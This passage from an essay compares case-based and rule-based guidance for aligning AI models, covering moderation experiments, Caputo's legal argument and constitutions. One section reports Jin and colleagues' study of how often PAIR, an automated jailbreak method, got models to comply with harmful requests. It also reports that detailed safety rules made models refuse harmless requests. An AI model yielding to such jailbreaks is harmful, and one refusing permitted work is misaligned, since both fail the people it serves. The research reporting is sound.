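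They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers, whom they divided according to whether toxic posts had ever targeted them personally. Some participants received the community's guidelines or a list of rules for rating toxicity. Others received the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one, together with the decisions, and marked which of them applied. The most common decision among the marked cases then became the verdict. GPT-4 Turbo, a model that newer ones have long overtaken, did the same tasks. A verdict counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had actually done, or the average rating of the relevant group. The advantage of cases over rules, in percentage points of accuracy, was as follows:

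| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These differences are large, but the test favoured the cases. The past decisions came from the same moderators and raters as the answer key, so they carried information about habits that no guideline contained. Both groups of toxicity raters received the same rules, although Chen and Zhang had chosen the groups because they rate posts differently. Separate rules for each group might have closed some of the gap. GPT-4 Turbo also made 15 separate judgments for each verdict when using cases, but only one when using rules. The human result for r/Coronavirus is based on a single batch of ten comments.

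Participants who had marked the relevant cases also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow those cases. In the four groups where cases had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules, so the advantage depended on making the precedents binding. This is some evidence for the lawyers' idea that precedent has to constrain a judge as well as inform her. But participants also scored lower if they departed from a precedent because they thought the moderators had been wrong. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people discuss who was at fault in personal conflicts, the pattern was reversed, and free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that the community's tolerance of doubtful comments made precedents less useful there.

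Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared detailed safety rules with a short instruction accompanied by illustrative cases, as guidance for refusing dangerous requests. They give the example of a teacher who wants students to practise attacking a simple website that the class hosts itself. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would also block this exercise, although it endangers nobody.

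In their first experiment, the researchers put the rules or the cases into the prompt. They then measured how often PAIR, an automatic method of rewording harmful requests, got a model to comply:

| Model | No safety instructions | Detailed rules | Short instruction and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought 8B | 84% | 56% | 48% |

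Cases did better than detailed rules with every model, but both Llama models resisted the attack best with no safety instructions. Detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. The researchers suggest that the rules make a model focus too much on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

In a second experiment, they trained models on 500 examples of reasoning from either the rules or the cases. PAIR succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts against the Llama 3 8B model trained with rules and 30 per cent against the one trained with cases. For Deepthought, the difference was about one percentage point.

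Jin and colleagues conclude that cases are preferable to long lists of rules. But their instructions with cases are also much shorter, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers selected the cases or had models generate them, so the results don't show whether the public's judgments would make good guidance.

### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

The main attraction of a repository is political. Feng and colleagues want an AI system to serve people whose values conflict, and Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues at length that cases could make this easier. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, drafted the article in spring 2024 and published it in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2025, before it appeared online again in May 2026. He discloses that he has since begun to collaborate with the University of Washington team. His argument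 runs roughly like this:

1. A principle such as "be fair" leaves a model to interpret "fair" from patterns in its training data. The people who wrote the principle can't reliably predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation.
2. People disagree about principles, and a vote on them shuts out the minority. When Anthropic asked about a thousand people to help write a constitution, they split into two groups that disagreed strongly on some points, such as whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. The final 75 principles reflected the majority's views.
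3. People who disagree about principles can still agree on cases. They may all accept that an online service should treat a child differently from an adult, whatever their reasons. This is Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement.
4. Cases of this kind show a model what a value requires in practice, so its behaviour in similar situations should be easier to predict.

The third step is an empirical claim that the public's ratings of the repository could test. It is not obviously true, since the independent ethicists in the Andersons' test sometimes split evenly over a concrete case.

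Caputo acknowledges that, when he wrote, nobody had used the approach to train or align a language model. He also accepts Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, so nobody can fully predict which similarities a model will pick up from the repository. If the ratings change when a player turns 18, the model may learn that adulthood matters, or it may learn something about the wording. Caputo thinks it is impractical to rule out every wrong lesson by adding more examples, because that would require cases for almost every possible situation.

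He also objects that the experts' choice of dimensions narrows the range of views before the public has any say. He would drop the experts and have members of the public choose principles. A language model would write cases that test those principles, and people would decide the cases and explain their decisions. If people who had chosen different principles picked the same outcome, the model could treat that outcome as a fixed point.

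This would give the public more influence, but it would also give a great deal to the model that writes the cases. If the model never writes a version in which the advertisers collect data, few people will think to mention data collection. The lawyers in the workshops did think of it, because they knew what privacy law covers.

### Judges, features and conflicts

HYPO relied on courts, SIROCCO on a professional board and GenEth on ethicists. A repository relies on members of the public, who have no special authority or expertise. According to the project page, people can accept a decision they disagree with if they consider the process legitimate and had a voice in it. That is a reasonable standard for a chatbot used by the general public. Paid crowd workers meet it only if they represent the people the chatbot affects, and the team treats using them as only a first step.

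Experts provide the relevant features, as they did in GenEth. Because the raters also decide which way each feature counts, the public supplies more of the norm than the courts did in HYPO. Chen and Zhang's method has no list of features. A program finds cases with similar texts, and a person or a model marks the ones that apply without saying why. A later reader can therefore see which precedents were used to decide a case, but not which similarities made them apply.

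The designs differ most over conflicting judgments. Contradictory precedents can stop Horty's reason model from working, and the Andersons want machines to stay out of matters on which ethicists disagree. Chen and Zhang count votes among the precedents that someone has marked as applicable, and break ties in favour of the most similar case. Their system always produces a verdict, but a single very close precedent can be outvoted by two loosely similar ones, whereas HYPO would have ranked the close one first.

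Feng and colleagues give no rule for combining ratings that diverge. If half the raters want a detailed answer for the game company and half want a refusal, both responses get middling average ratings, and a model could easily treat the disagreement as indifference. A majority vote would avoid this but exclude the minority's view, which was Caputo's complaint about the collective constitution. Cases reduce this problem only to the extent that people agree about them.

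### What written principles do better

Anyone can read a short constitution and object to a sentence in it. Developers can also change one principle and have a model grade the answers again, but to change a repository's policy on children, they would have to find every case that involves a minor and collect new ratings. A principle also applies, however vaguely, to a request that resembles no stored case.

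Vague principles can work well. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model recognised harmful answers better than one trained on human ratings, although more specific principles gave the researchers better control over particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers worried that such a general instruction lets the model decide what "good" means. That worry concerns unfamiliar situations, and nobody has shown that a model guided by a case repository would handle those better.

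Principles also take little effort to apply. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model revises its answers to fit a constitution as it produces them, without further training or new human judgments. The method uses a fifth to a half as many tokens as adaptations of other self-correction methods. A repository, by contrast, needs many human ratings before it can guide any answers.

The University of Washington team wants cases to supplement principles, and one way to do this is to use cases to write better rules. Two of its members worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to build a tool for this. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the tool with a class that has to agree on a policy for using AI in written responses to its reading. One draft bans AI completely. In one case, Lukas has an AI summarise a paper. In another, Min, who is not a native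 speaker, has it correct her grammar, and in a third, Sam has it turn his bullet points into a paragraph. A student who supports the ban might want an exception for Min, and would then have to work out whether its wording also allows Sam's paragraph.
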